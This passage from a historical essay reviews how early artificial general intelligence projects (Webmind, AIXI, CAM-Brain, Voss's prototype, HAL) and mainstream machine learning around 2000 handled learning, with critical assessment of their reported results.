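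Webmind used methods of this general kind to learn why people liked some e-mails better than others. Goertzel said the hard part was turning the e-mails into numbers, which required some understanding of the words. Other parts of Webmind had to supply background knowledge and decide which data to examine. He complained that with machine learning systems, people had to do this work themselves by preparing the "input vectors", the lists of numbers from which a program learns.

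That was a fair criticism of most learning programs in 2001, but it applies only when people have to prepare the input. Later networks learned their own ways of representing images and text, so they could do by pattern-finding much of what Goertzel had assigned to the rest of the mind.

The team preferred methods that were "less brainlike but more efficient" than feedforward networks. This was reasonable for small problems with well-prepared data, where quite different methods often perform about equally well, but it did not test what such networks could do with far more data and computing power.

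### The methods and their jobs

Much of the company's expertise in machine learning came from New Zealand. John Cleary, a computer scientist from the University of Waikato, joined with several of his former students. Their statistical methods descended partly from PURR-PUSS, a program by Cleary's teacher John Andreae that learned by interacting with people. The team also used Weka, a free collection of learning programs developed at Waikato. These were the main methods:

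| Method | How it works | Use in Webmind |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Varies and recombines small programs, keeping those that score best | Sorting items into known categories, finding causes in numerical data, learning procedures, setting parameters |
| Support vector machines, from Weka | Find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples | Sorting items into known categories |
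| Expectation-maximization | Alternates between estimating which cluster each item belongs to and adjusting the clusters | Finding categories that nobody had supplied |
| Statistical analysis of time series | Looks for trends and correlations | Predicting prices and other numbers |

Genetic programming had the largest role. A programmer could make almost any object in Webmind evolve by defining how it mutated, how it combined with another, and how to score the result. For the hardest problems, such as learning procedures, evolution was supposed to propose candidates while the reasoning module estimated how useful each would be. This made genetic programming a component of Webmind's thinking, whereas the methods from Weka were closer to tools. Goertzel saw no other way to solve extremely difficult learning problems, but in March 2001 the team still listed combining evolution with reasoning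 as current work.

### Predicting markets from the news

Lisa Pazer, a co-founder who had been a Wall Street analyst, suggested the idea for the first product. According to Goertzel, she had been frustrated that the analysts who studied numbers and those who studied news worked in separate rooms. She asked whether a program could combine the two kinds of analysis.

An early company paper by Goertzel explains how Webmind did this for a market such as the Dow Jones index:

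1. The system reads the market news for each day.
2. It searches its concepts for one whose relevance to the day's news is a useful guide to trading that market.
3. It records the relevance of that concept on each day, which turns the text into a series of numbers.
4. A genetic algorithm looks for trading rules that combine this series with conventional indicators, such as recent price changes.

Goertzel and Pazer (2003), in *Method of numerical times series prediction based on non-numerical time series*, patented the general idea almost two years after the company closed. The early paper compares predictions made with and without the text, and gives the annual profit from simulated trading:

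| Market | Correct direction without text | Correct direction with text | Profit without text | Profit with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

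These results are too good to accept without knowing how the company ran the test. The system searched for concepts and rules that fitted the market, and Goertzel's account doesn't mention checking them on days that weren't used in the search. Without that check, rules that fitted the market by chance can't be told apart from rules that predict it. Suppose someone tries 10,000 indicators, each no better than a coin toss, on a year of 250 trading days. About ten of them will be right on at least 60% of the days. A trader who follows the majority of nine such indicators, each right on 60% of the days and with unrelated errors, will be right on about 73% of those days, but on only about half of new days.

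Adding text gives the search many more indicators to choose from, which could improve the fit to old data even if the news were useless for prediction. The figures don't show whether this happened. *Evaluating Sentiment in Financial News Articles*, a later study of a different system, found much smaller effects. That system predicted the direction of a price best from articles with a negative tone, and it was right on 50.9% of them, against 50% for chance.

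The company reported even more favorable results to the trade press. Rogers reported its claim that text had raised the profits of five trading models by 300% to more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. In the early paper, which also covers five markets, profits rose by less than 300% in three of them. The company may have been describing a different test, but its claims do not independently support the table.

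Results from real trading would have been better evidence. By 2001 a small group of investors had set up a fund based on the Market Predictor, but Goertzel did not report its returns. He had found it almost impossible to convince people that the system worked, because so many others were selling market predictors that did not work.

At first the engine analyzed the text and a separate program analyzed the numbers. The team then found it could build a simpler system with only the processes needed for prediction, and this became the product. If the original figures were sound, they showed that text analysis was useful, but not that it required a general mind.

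### Sorting messages

The team learned a similar lesson from text classification. In early 1999 they wanted to pick out the best messages on financial boards, and hoped to do it by showing people the messages that the Market Predictor used to predict prices. This worked badly because the patterns that helped to predict prices were no use for picking out good messages. A hundred messages saying "Microsoft sucks", for example, might help to predict the share price without being worth reading.

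They turned to fairly standard methods for sorting documents and added new ways of representing the text, some of which used pieces of the engine's code. The first version, NewsCruncher, attracted interest but did not sell. Its successor, the more general Webmind Classification System, gained a few customers in 2000, including the US office of a large Swiss bank and NetCurrents, which produced daily summaries of what people were writing online about particular companies.

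Goertzel claimed that this classifier was 98% accurate, while competing products managed only 40 to 60%. He didn't name the products, the documents or the categories, all of which affect the comparison. For example, if 1 in 100 messages concerns a takeover, a program that never reports one is right 99% of the time. Researchers elsewhere had already published results on shared collections of documents, so others could check them. In *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel made the weaker claim that methods simpler than the full engine could classify text "reasonably" well. That is easy to believe, since there were paying customers.

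### Learning language from text

Simpler methods did not work for learning language. The team wanted Webmind to do this by extracting patterns from text, without anyone labeling the words or marking the grammar. In the design Goertzel described, the system would first group words into categories. For example, "price", "dollar" and "market" can all fill the gap in "the ___ fell", which is evidence that they are the same part of speech. The system would then use methods from attractor neural networks to refine the links between words according to context.

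Goertzel reported that unsupervised learning had not worked adequately, "as has traditionally been the case", but gave no measurements. The team then used material that linguists had prepared, including the Penn Treebank (a collection of sentences, many from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which people have marked the grammatical structure), XTag (a hand-written grammar of English) and databases of word forms. The program could learn or adopt rules from these sources, but Goertzel thought a mind also had to be able to change those rules through its own experience.

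Baby Webmind was meant to give the program experiences of its own that it could relate words to. People would type to it in a chat window, work with it on computer files, and press buttons to reward or punish it. If someone mentioned moving to a new house, the program might understand this through its experience of moving files from one directory to another. In April 2001, Goertzel wrote that this part of the system was not yet working.

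The team had alternated between statistics, grammatical rules and learning by interaction before deciding to combine all three. Statistics gave the engine a quick, shallow reading of large amounts of text. Goertzel accepted that sophisticated enough statistical methods might eventually find subtle patterns of meaning, but he expected them to have the most trouble with pragmatics, which concerns why people say things when they do. He wrote that even pragmatics might be learnable with enough time and resources, but he considered this possibility "not relevant to actual learning in the physical universe".

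Language models have since shown that statistical learning was relevant, since they learn grammar, and much of what people mean by their words, mainly by predicting text. Companies then use human ratings to improve how the models respond. This is a little like Baby Webmind's reward button, but by that stage the models have already learned the language, without needing a world of files in which to learn it.

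The failure of 1998 to 2000 therefore shows that one team could not make its methods work on the computers it had. It was sensible for a start-up to try something else, but Goertzel treated a limit of the available resources as a nearly permanent limit on learning from text.

### Rule export

By 2001 the engine was too slow for most products, so the team looked for a way to use its knowledge without running it for every customer. Their solution was rule export. The engine would find relations among the words and concepts in a set of documents and export them as rules, which a much lighter program could use to describe other documents. Goertzel compared the exported rules to a "superintelligent, optimized thesaurus".

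An invented example shows how this could help a classifier. Suppose that a program looking for messages about takeovers has learned the score

2 × (takeover feature) − 1

and selects every message that scores above zero. Without the engine, the feature is 1 if the word "takeover" occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A message about "a rival bidder" scores −1, so the program misses it. If the engine has exported a rule that "bidder" indicates a takeover with a strength of 0.8, the feature becomes 0.8 and the score rises to 0.6. The program now selects the message, although the classifier itself has not changed.

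The same rule would wrongly select a message about a bidder at an art auction. Goertzel said the engine could export rules for a particular field as well as general ones, which should reduce such errors. He also saw an advantage over expert systems, programs whose rules come from human specialists. People often cannot explain how they do something, but programmers could inspect the engine to see what it had learned, though he admitted that this was sometimes hard.

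In Yudkowsky's comparison with a calculator, a mind uses a simple method as a tool. Rule export reversed this relationship, since a simple statistical method used the output of the proposed mind. Engineers now do something similar with language models when they feed the numbers a large network computes for a text into a small classifier. Having a computationally demanding system prepare features for a simpler one was a sound idea, but in the modern version the demanding system is also a trained network.

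It is unclear whether Webmind's rules were better than a simpler thesaurus. A program can find many related words by counting which ones occur in the same documents. The team could have measured what the engine added by testing one classifier with no thesaurus, with a thesaurus made by counting, and with the engine's rules, but Goertzel reported no such comparison. When the company closed, staff in Brazil were still testing whether parts of the engine's code would improve the classifier.

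### The cost of the integrated design

Goertzel thought the products showed only that narrow methods are enough for narrow tasks. In his experience, the best way to build one ability in isolation was often very different from the best way to build it as part of a mind. A document sorter, for example, doesn't have to apply what it learns to other tasks, such as holding a conversation. On this view, selling simple classifiers didn't contradict the company's claim that a mind needs something else.

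That explanation fits everything that happened, but so does a less favorable one, that the integrated design required a lot of extra computing and brought little or no benefit. The company would have ended up with the same simple products in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, the team needed a task on which the modules did better together than separately, by enough to justify the extra computing.

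The drawbacks of integrating the modules are well documented, but the benefit was mostly a prediction. The engine had more than 750,000 lines of Java, and Goertzel estimated that it was hundreds of times too slow even to teach seriously. In *Digital Intuition*, he wrote that the intelligence emerging from cooperation between modules "outweighs by far the mechanical inefficiency" of making them share one data structure. The same manuscript says that rigorous testing of the components, together and separately, had only recently begun in earnest.

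The less favorable explanation therefore fits the engine of 2001 better, at least for the tasks the company tried to sell. Integration might still have helped, but the engine was too slow for anyone to teach it well enough to find out. Goertzel, however, had no measured result to weigh against the success of the simpler programs.

Goertzel's own plans were also moving toward machine learning. He wrote that comparisons with the human mind were shaping the design less, and the practical demands of training and testing learning programs were shaping it more. The team planned to prepare sets of examples from which various parts of the engine could learn their procedures. Goertzel was also starting a company, Cognitive Bioscience, with about a dozen former Webmind staff. Its first products would look for patterns in data on gene and protein activity, and only later versions would combine these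 with other kinds of information.

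## Rival designs with learning at the core

Others who wanted to build a complete mind in those years gave learning a much larger role. Goertzel reviewed the competition in 2001 and saw no serious rival. He thought that Cyc, the project to write down all of common sense in logic, had given up the goal, and that MIT's robot project Cog would need decades. He considered a small Israeli company that was teaching a program to talk the closest thing to a competitor. He also discussed CAM-Brain, a project to evolve neural networks in special hardware. Marcus Hutter and Peter Voss published two more designs of this kind between 2000 and 2002.

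### Learning by eliminating programs

In April 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined an agent that starts knowing nothing about its world or task. He later called it AIXI. In each cycle the agent produces an output and receives an observation and a reward, and its only aim is to maximize the total reward. If it knew how likely each result of each action was, it could use ordinary decision theory to choose the best action. Hutter replaced that missing knowledge with a universal prior that Ray Solomonoff had invented in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

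Solomonoff treated every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data comes from. The prior probability of a string of observations *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*))

where *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum runs over all programs that make a fixed general-purpose computer print something beginning with *x*. The weight of a program is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so short explanations count for most, but every explanation that fits the data counts for something.

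AIXI gives the same weights to programs that compute how the world responds to its actions. It chooses the action with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₘ*)

The sum runs over the programs *q* that fit everything the agent has done and seen so far. The *r*s are the rewards that *q* would give from now until the last cycle if the agent also makes the best choice at every later step, given what it has seen by then.

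Suppose the agent has two levers. It has pulled the left one several times, receiving 1 point each time, and has never pulled the right one. A 20-bit program fits this history and gives 0 points for the right lever. A 23-bit program also fits but gives 5 points for the right lever. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if these were the only two candidates, their probabilities would be 8/9 and 1/9.

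With one turn left, the right lever is worth 5/9 of a point on average and the left lever 1 point, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten turns left, it can try the right lever once and then stay with whichever is better. It has a 1 in 9 chance of collecting 50 points and an 8 in 9 chance of collecting 9, which gives

(1/9 × 50) + (8/9 × 9) ≈ 13.6

Pulling only the left lever would bring 10, so AIXI tries the right one, even though nobody programmed it to be curious. Whatever happens next, one of the two programs will no longer fit the history, and AIXI will drop it. Hutter's review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this elimination of programs as the way AIXI learns.

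Hutter argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", though he admitted that it was hard to prove rigorously in what sense. "Unbiased" is also open to question, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. If another computer made the second program three bits shorter than the first, AIXI would pull the right lever even on its last turn. Such differences matter less as an agent gathers data, but it can do badly before it has enough.

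### Why nobody can run AIXI

To apply the rule exactly, the agent would have to determine which programs fit the history, and some programs run for a very long time before printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. An agent could improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how far off they still were.

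Hutter therefore described a version with limits. He assumed that some program at most *l* bits long, taking at most *t* steps per cycle, would behave intelligently enough. The limited agent considers every program of that size and follows the one with the best prospects. To keep the agent from following a program that overestimates its own performance, Hutter added a search for proofs about how well the programs perform. The agent then does at least as well as any program within the limits, but each cycle takes time on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of only 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰.

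Practical approximations do not consider every program. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published one that considered only predictors with a short memory, and that sampled possible futures instead of working through them all. Without being given the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and, less well, a simplified Pac-Man. That is impressive for a single program, but these games are far simpler than a page of English.

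AIXI looks like a clear example of what Yudkowsky called physics envy. Hutter asks in his review how an equation that fits on one line could capture the diversity and complexity of intelligence. It can because it tells the agent to search all programs, including every complicated one. AIXI shows that a short rule can specify very capable behavior if computing power is unlimited. This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which concerned machines that somebody could build, with limited computing power. A practical learner needs a way to find good programs without trying them all, and Hutter's theory did not provide one.

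### Neural circuits evolved in hardware

Hugo de Garis began his CAM-Brain project in Japan in 1993, aiming to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons. His chapter in the collection edited by Goertzel and Pennachin describes the resulting machine, which first ran in 1999. It contained 72 programmable chips, with circuits that software can rearrange, and it evolved small neural networks at electronic speed.

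Each network grew inside a cube of 13,824 cells, 24 on a side. The machine used a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell changes according to simple rules about its neighbors. An earlier three-dimensional version had needed more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into a chip, so de Garis simplified it. A string of about 100,000 bits determined which cells became neurons and in which directions their fibers grew. When the growth stopped, the neurons exchanged one-bit signals. Each incoming signal raised or lowered a neuron's count by one. When the count passed a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fired and its count returned to zero.

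To train a network, an engineer specified the output it should produce. The machine then grew about 100 networks from different strings, compared their outputs with the target, discarded the worst, and mutated and recombined the best. After several hundred generations, which took a few seconds, it stored the best network in memory as a module. The memory could hold up to 64,000 modules, with about 75 million neurons in total. The finished brain was supposed to control Robokitty, a life-sized robot kitten with about 23 motors and hundreds of behaviors.

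The published results are modest and come from software simulations. In one, the network had to output a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and the best network switched a few steps late. In another, a network followed an irregular curve fairly well for a while and then diverged from it. De Garis took this as a limit on how much one module could learn, and proposed chaining several together, each producing a short stretch of the curve.

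Goertzel criticized the project for having a hardware platform but no clear account of how to get a mind out of it. He compared it with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer he had once tried. He suggested that Webmind could use de Garis's machine as a fast server for genetic programming, which would have made de Garis's proposed brain a component of Goertzel's own system.

The criticism was fair, and de Garis came close to making it himself when he wrote that the greatest challenge was designing the architecture of the brains. In CAM-Brain, the most literally neural of the rival designs, evolution found the wiring inside each module, but engineers had to decide what each module was for, how to score it, and how to connect it to the others. De Garis allowed half an hour of thought per module, which comes to 32,000 hours for the full brain.

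The training method was also weak. Each trial gave the machine one score for a whole network, and it had tens of thousands of trials to set about 100,000 bits. The machine could not use backpropagation because its neurons, like many of Webmind's steps, were all-or-nothing.

De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which received its machine in the summer of 2000 and went bankrupt in June 2001, two months after Webmind closed. Starlab had not finished paying for the machine, so the builder, who could reach it over the internet, switched it off. He also stopped updating the other three machines, and none of the four ever worked as intended. Tests of single modules had only just begun, and nobody found out how far the approach could go. By July 2002 de Garis was at Utah State University, planning a successor with a million modules. He conceded that this was too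 many for people to design one by one, and that evolution would have to do some of the work of combining them.

### One network of stored patterns

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss (2002) rejected design by evolution as inefficient and opaque. His company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., was building a prototype in which people would engineer the learning mechanisms and the system would acquire almost everything else. He did not want databases of facts or programs for particular skills. He planned for the prototype to reach roughly the level of an animal first, and considered work on language or formal logic at that stage "a costly sideshow".

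The system stored everything it learned in one network of nodes and links. Each node held a pattern, which Voss represented as a vector, a list of numbers for the features that the senses had measured. Some links recorded that patterns had occurred close together in time or space. Spreading activation made related patterns easier to recognize. Other links connected patterns to actions, and rewards made these links stronger or weaker.

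Voss kept his algorithms secret but named their sources. One was lazy learning, in which a program stores examples and generalizes from them only when it meets a new case. Another was Growing Neural Gas, which Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. Its nodes are points among the data. When an input arrives, the nearest node moves a little towards it. If a node stands for objects with size 0.40 and brightness 0.70, and the system sees one with size 0.50 and brightness 0.60, moving the node a tenth of the way puts it at 0.41 and 0.69. The node's neighbors move less. The method periodically adds a new node where the existing ones fit worst, so the network becomes dense where there is a lot to distinguish. Voss's system had a similar step that merged a new pattern into an old one if the difference was small enough to be noise. He called this "nudging" and compared it to Hebbian learning.

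Voss called his approach connectionist, and Goertzel and Pennachin placed it loosely among the neural network designs. His design is a network with learning at its core, but its nodes store whole patterns, whereas an ordinary neural network has simple units and stores its knowledge in the weights. The design is closer to a well-organized memory of examples. It also has much in common with Webmind, including several types of node and link and spreading activation for short-term memory. The main difference is that Webmind's programmers had written rules of reasoning, while Voss expected reasoning to develop from pattern matching.

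Voss criticized Novamente, Webmind's successor, over that difference in a part of the chapter he wrote with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They argued that hand-written reasoning brings in meanings from the programmer rather than from the system's own interaction with the world, and that such a system was therefore likely to be brittle, as older symbolic programs had been.

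Voss objected to backpropagation for a different reason than Yudkowsky did. He called it one of the most powerful methods of supervised training, but poorly suited to learning a little at a time. This was a real weakness, because a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Voss also contrasted backpropagation with learning that needs no teacher, but that contrast has not held up. Language models are trained by backpropagation to predict the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the correct answers.

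Voss still wanted a seed AI. The system would first use its basic skills to learn about the world, and in a second phase it would understand its own design well enough to improve it. Its nodes, links and settings would therefore be available to it as input, like data from any other sense. For this reason Voss thought that a design could have learning at its core and still be open to inspection, although someone who can read a million stored patterns may still not understand how they work together.

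The prototype ran on an ordinary PC and could process several complex patterns per second against more than a million stored features. Voss proposed to test it as a security monitor, as an assistant that names objects, and as an explorer of mazes, all without programming it for each task. He gave no scores for these tests. His claim that language and logic need no further basic mechanism was bold in 2002, and language models have made it more plausible. However, their developers started with language, without first building an animal's ability to perceive and act, which Voss had advised against.

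### Conversation from statistics

The company that Goertzel regarded as his closest competitor started from language. Its head of research, Jason Hutchens, had already built a conversation program called MegaHAL at the University of Western Australia. *Introducing MegaHAL* (Hutchens and Alder, 1998) describes how it worked. The program treated words, and the spaces or punctuation between them, as symbols, and counted which symbol followed each sequence of four. Four symbols usually contain two words, so MegaHAL predicted each word from the two before it. A second model worked backwards, predicting each word from the two after it.

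To reply, MegaHAL picked a keyword from what the user had typed and built sentences outward from it in both directions. It could produce hundreds of candidates per second, and it chose the one with the most surprising keywords, which made its replies original but did nothing to make them sensible. A keyword's surprise is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to the word, so a keyword with a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/64 scores 6.

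MegaHAL learned from encyclopedia entries, film scripts, quotations, old contest transcripts and its users. After a user told it that Roentgen had discovered X-rays, it could answer when asked who discovered them. A clergyman spent hours teaching it about the love of Jesus and kept getting blasphemous replies. Hutchens and Alder wrote that it "generates gibberish mostly" and was definitely not an artificial intelligence.

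Hutchens had a more ambitious plan at Artificial Intelligence NV, near Tel Aviv. Turing had suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult one. *Creating AI* (2001), by Treister-Goren and Hutchens, describes an attempt to do this with a program code-named HAL. It began with almost no assumptions about language and received all its information about the world as typed characters.

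HAL consisted mostly of two statistical models, one that predicted the next symbol and one that predicted which outputs would earn a reward. Anat Treister-Goren, who ran the training department, and her colleagues talked to HAL through a chat window. If HAL wrote a bad ending, the trainer deleted it and typed a better one. The text the trainer kept counted as rewarded, and the point where the deletion began counted as punished.

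The program improved its predictions in three ways:

- Chunking joined two symbols that often occurred together into a new one. HAL might join "b" and "a", then "l" and "l", and finally the two pairs to make "ball". In this way it could pick up about six words from a page of dialogue, although nobody had told it that words exist.
- Classification put two symbols that behaved alike into a class. If "mommy" and "daddy" belong together, then having seen "daddy gone" makes "mommy gone" more likely too.
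- Correction took a chunk or class apart again if it turned out to be unhelpful in some context.

A psycholinguist from outside the company read an unedited transcript and judged that HAL talked like a 15-month-old. HAL used about ten words, mostly nouns, and responded suitably to about 60. A later version, which the company put at 18 months, could produce short strings of words like "daddy work bye bye". When its trainer mentioned taking bananas to the park, it replied that monkeys eat bananas, a phrase it had stored from an earlier conversation about the zoo.

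Treister-Goren and Hutchens described the first result as passing the Turing test at the level of a 15-month-old. This is generous, because babies say so little that almost any short string of nouns might pass. The psycholinguist's report also shows how much a reader can read into the output. Even after learning that HAL was a program, she attributed its error of writing "block" for "book" to the similar sounds of the two words, although HAL had never heard a sound.

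### What became of the bet on prediction

In August 2001 The Tribune (2001), an Indian newspaper, reported that the company expected HAL to reach human intelligence in about a decade. On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky said he could only guess at the company's theory because it was unpublished, but he put its chance of passing the Turing test within ten years at zero unless it changed to a completely new theory. He guessed that HAL's babble was "every bit as dumb" as it looked, and not a simple case of something that could grow. Goertzel was less dismissive. He thought the company was three to five years behind Webmind and could become a threat if it hired many more engineers and a wider range of experts. His main objection was that the company worked on the statistics of language and not on "deep cognition".

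Both men were right about the company. According to a blog post, *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010), Hutchens left in 2001, and years later the company's website offered a chatbot not much better than earlier, simple programs. One blogger's impression is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that HAL ever matured.

HAL's basic approach did much better than the company. The language models of 2026 also combine predicting the next symbol with learning from rewards. Most of them build their symbols roughly as HAL did, by repeatedly joining characters that often occur together. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that in five-minute tests, people who talked to both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. HAL's builders had hoped to pass an adult test by about 2011.

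HAL lacked a good way to share what it learned between contexts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-word sequences, so a program that counts what follows each sequence will almost never have a count for the current one. Sorting the words into 100 classes reduces the number to 100 million, but then the program can no longer distinguish between words in the same class. A large neural network avoids this tradeoff by representing each word as a list of numbers and combining these lists over many layers. Two contexts can then be alike in some respects and different in others, and what the network learns from one improves its predictions for the other. Academic researchers were already trying this on a small scale.

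The data also differed. A trainer typing all day produces a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another, whereas HAL's builders thought that patient teaching was essential. MegaHAL, with its scripts and encyclopedias, was closer to the later models in this respect than HAL was.

Yudkowsky's guess that HAL would not scale up was therefore right about the program but wrong about the principle of learning language by prediction. Goertzel made a similar mistake when he ranked HAL behind Webmind because of the feature that later mattered most.

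### Which kind of learning was marginal

The four designs divided the work between people and learning in very different ways:

| Design | What people supply | What the system learns | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A choice rule, a universal computer and a source of reward | Which programs could be producing its observations and rewards | Its own actions and their results |
| CAM-Brain | The purpose of each module, its test and the connections between modules | The wiring inside each module | Target signals chosen by engineers |
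| Voss's prototype | Feature detectors, learning procedures and a control system | Patterns, associations and responses | Data from its senses, rewards and some teaching |
| HAL | Two kinds of statistical model and procedures for forming chunks and classes | Words, classes of words and suitable replies | Typed conversation with corrections |

AIXI has the least built in, and it cannot run. CAM-Brain had so much built in that its engineers could hardly have finished it. Voss's prototype and HAL were in between and ran on the hardware of the time, but neither combined a very large supply of data with a method that could use it.

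Learning was therefore not marginal across the period's designs for a complete mind, although that word fits seed AI and, less exactly, Webmind. These four designs are not a fair sample, because they were chosen for the role they gave to learning. Goertzel and Pennachin's collection is a somewhat better guide. Apart from the introduction, it has chapters by ten authors or teams. By a generous count, six of them put learning or some other automatic search at the center: Voss, de Garis, Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Łukasz Kaiser, who worked on searching for programs, and Vladimir Red'ko, who worked on simulated evolution. The other four include Yudkowsky, the editors, and Wang, with his reasoning system NARS.

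In their introduction, Goertzel and Pennachin write that most ambitious attempts at general intelligence had been symbolic, and that neural networks had inspired fewer. The six authors who relied on learning mostly used other methods. None based a design on a large network trained by backpropagation, and de Garis, the only one who used simulated neurons throughout, evolved them instead.

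## Machine learning research in the same years

While Yudkowsky, Goertzel and their rivals were designing complete minds, university and company researchers were training neural networks by backpropagation for much smaller jobs, such as reading handwritten digits. By 2000 many of their colleagues had lost interest in networks too, but they still believed in learning from data and had moved to other statistical methods.

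### The standing of neural networks around 2000

In 2003 three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favor in the previous five years. They recalled that the organizers of the 2000 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, then known as NIPS, had said that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers with titles that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods (ways of approximating probability models too complex to calculate exactly) were more likely to be.

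This correlation is striking for a conference with "neural" in its name, but it was reported second-hand and without figures. The stronger researchers may have already moved to newer topics, which would explain it without any prejudice among reviewers. Simard and colleagues were also arguing for neural networks, so they had a reason to present them as underrated. But Platt had invented a widely used way of training support vector machines, so he was unlikely to be biased toward networks.

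KDnuggets (2000), a data mining newsletter, listed NIPS workshops on kernel-based learning (which includes support vector machines), geometric methods in learning theory, and software for Bayesian analysis. Researchers were still working on neural networks. At the same conference, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000) presented *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, which described a network that predicted the next word of a text, an early relative of today's language models.

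Mainstream researchers' doubts about neural networks had little to do with Yudkowsky's or Goertzel's. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought it took "arcane black magic" to get the best results from a network. Someone had to choose the number of layers, the step size, the starting weights and when to stop training, and two runs from different random starts could reach different solutions. These complaints were about reliability, and they don't imply that a mind must be able to read its own weights or that people must write its parts by hand. The designers of complete minds shared the mainstream's low opinion of networks, but mainstream researchers replaced them with other trained models, which neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel would have accepted as the core of a mind.

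### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that is as far as possible from both. Suppose a program has to recognize messages about takeovers by how often the word "bid" occurs. Three messages on other subjects contain it 0, 1 and 2 times, and three about takeovers contain it 4, 5 and 9 times. Any threshold between 2 and 4 sorts all six correctly. The SVM sets the threshold at 3, because that leaves the most room on both sides for new messages that differ slightly from the old ones. Only the messages at 2 and 4, the support vectors, determine the threshold, so it would still be 3 if the message at 9 had contained the word 90 times.

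With many features, the method looks for the smallest weights **w** for which every example satisfies

*y* × (**w** · **x** + *b*) ≥ 1

where **x** is the list of features, *b* is a constant, and *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The gap between the classes, called the margin, is 2 divided by the length of **w**, so small weights mean a wide margin. In the example, the weight is 1 and *b* is −3. The messages at 4 and 2 both give exactly 1, and the margin is 2. Real data often overlap, so practical versions allow some examples on the wrong side at a cost. A kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two examples, lets the boundary curve.

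Support vector machines were very attractive to researchers tired of tuning neural networks. Once they had chosen the kernel and the penalty for mistakes, the problem had one best solution, which did not depend on a random start. Vladimir Vapnik, the method's main inventor, had also developed a theory that linked the expected error on new examples to the width of the margin, and not directly to the number of features. Nobody had a comparable theory for neural networks.

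### Handwritten digits

In 1998 Yann LeCun of AT&T and three colleagues published a large comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits. They used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Half of each set came from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, whose writing was messier. The training and test sets had no writers in common, so a method could not succeed by memorizing a person's handwriting.

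LeCun's own entry, LeNet-5, was a convolutional network, with the same detectors at every position. Its early layers find simple features, and later layers combine these at a coarser resolution. It had exactly 60,000 adjustable weights. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, list the results of that comparison and of many later tests. These are some of the early ones:

| Method | Errors on the test set |
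|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbor (copies the label of the most similar training image) | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network with 300 middle units | 4.7% |
| SVM with a standard kernel | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with extra distorted images | 0.8% |
| SVM, with extra distorted images | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, with extra distorted images | 0.7% |

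The best networks and the best SVM were practically tied, since the difference between 0.7% and 0.8% is ten images out of 10,000. Corinna Cortes had published the standard form of the SVM with Vapnik in 1995, and both worked at AT&T, so the SVM results came from people who already knew the method.

The ordinary network did much worse than the SVM, which shows how much the convolutional design helped. An SVM with a standard kernel has no information about which pixels are neighbors, so it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. LeCun's group considered the SVM's accuracy excellent for a method with so little built-in knowledge. But it needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, about 35 times as many as LeNet-5.

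SVMs then took the lead. By 2002 one had reached an error rate of 0.56%, according to LeCun and colleagues. A year later, Simard and colleagues reduced the error to 0.4% with a convolutional network, mostly by making more training data. They shifted every pixel by a small random amount and smoothed the shifts so that neighboring pixels moved together, which imitates the wobble of a hand. With these images, even an ordinary network's error fell from 1.6% to 0.7%. Their convolutional network needed none of the special tricks that had given training its bad reputation, and they suspected that some of those tricks had only compensated for slow computers.

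LeCun's group also worked on building a system from different modules, which caused Webmind so much trouble. They pointed out that backpropagation works through any arrangement of modules, not just layers of similar units, as long as each module can compute how a change in its input or its weights would affect its output. Their system for reading bank checks had separate stages for finding the amount, cutting it into characters, recognizing them and choosing the most plausible reading. They could train these stages together to reduce the whole system's errors, and a commercial version read several million checks a day. So by 1998 a working system could have specialized parts trained by a single rule, though only for a narrow job.

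### Sorting documents

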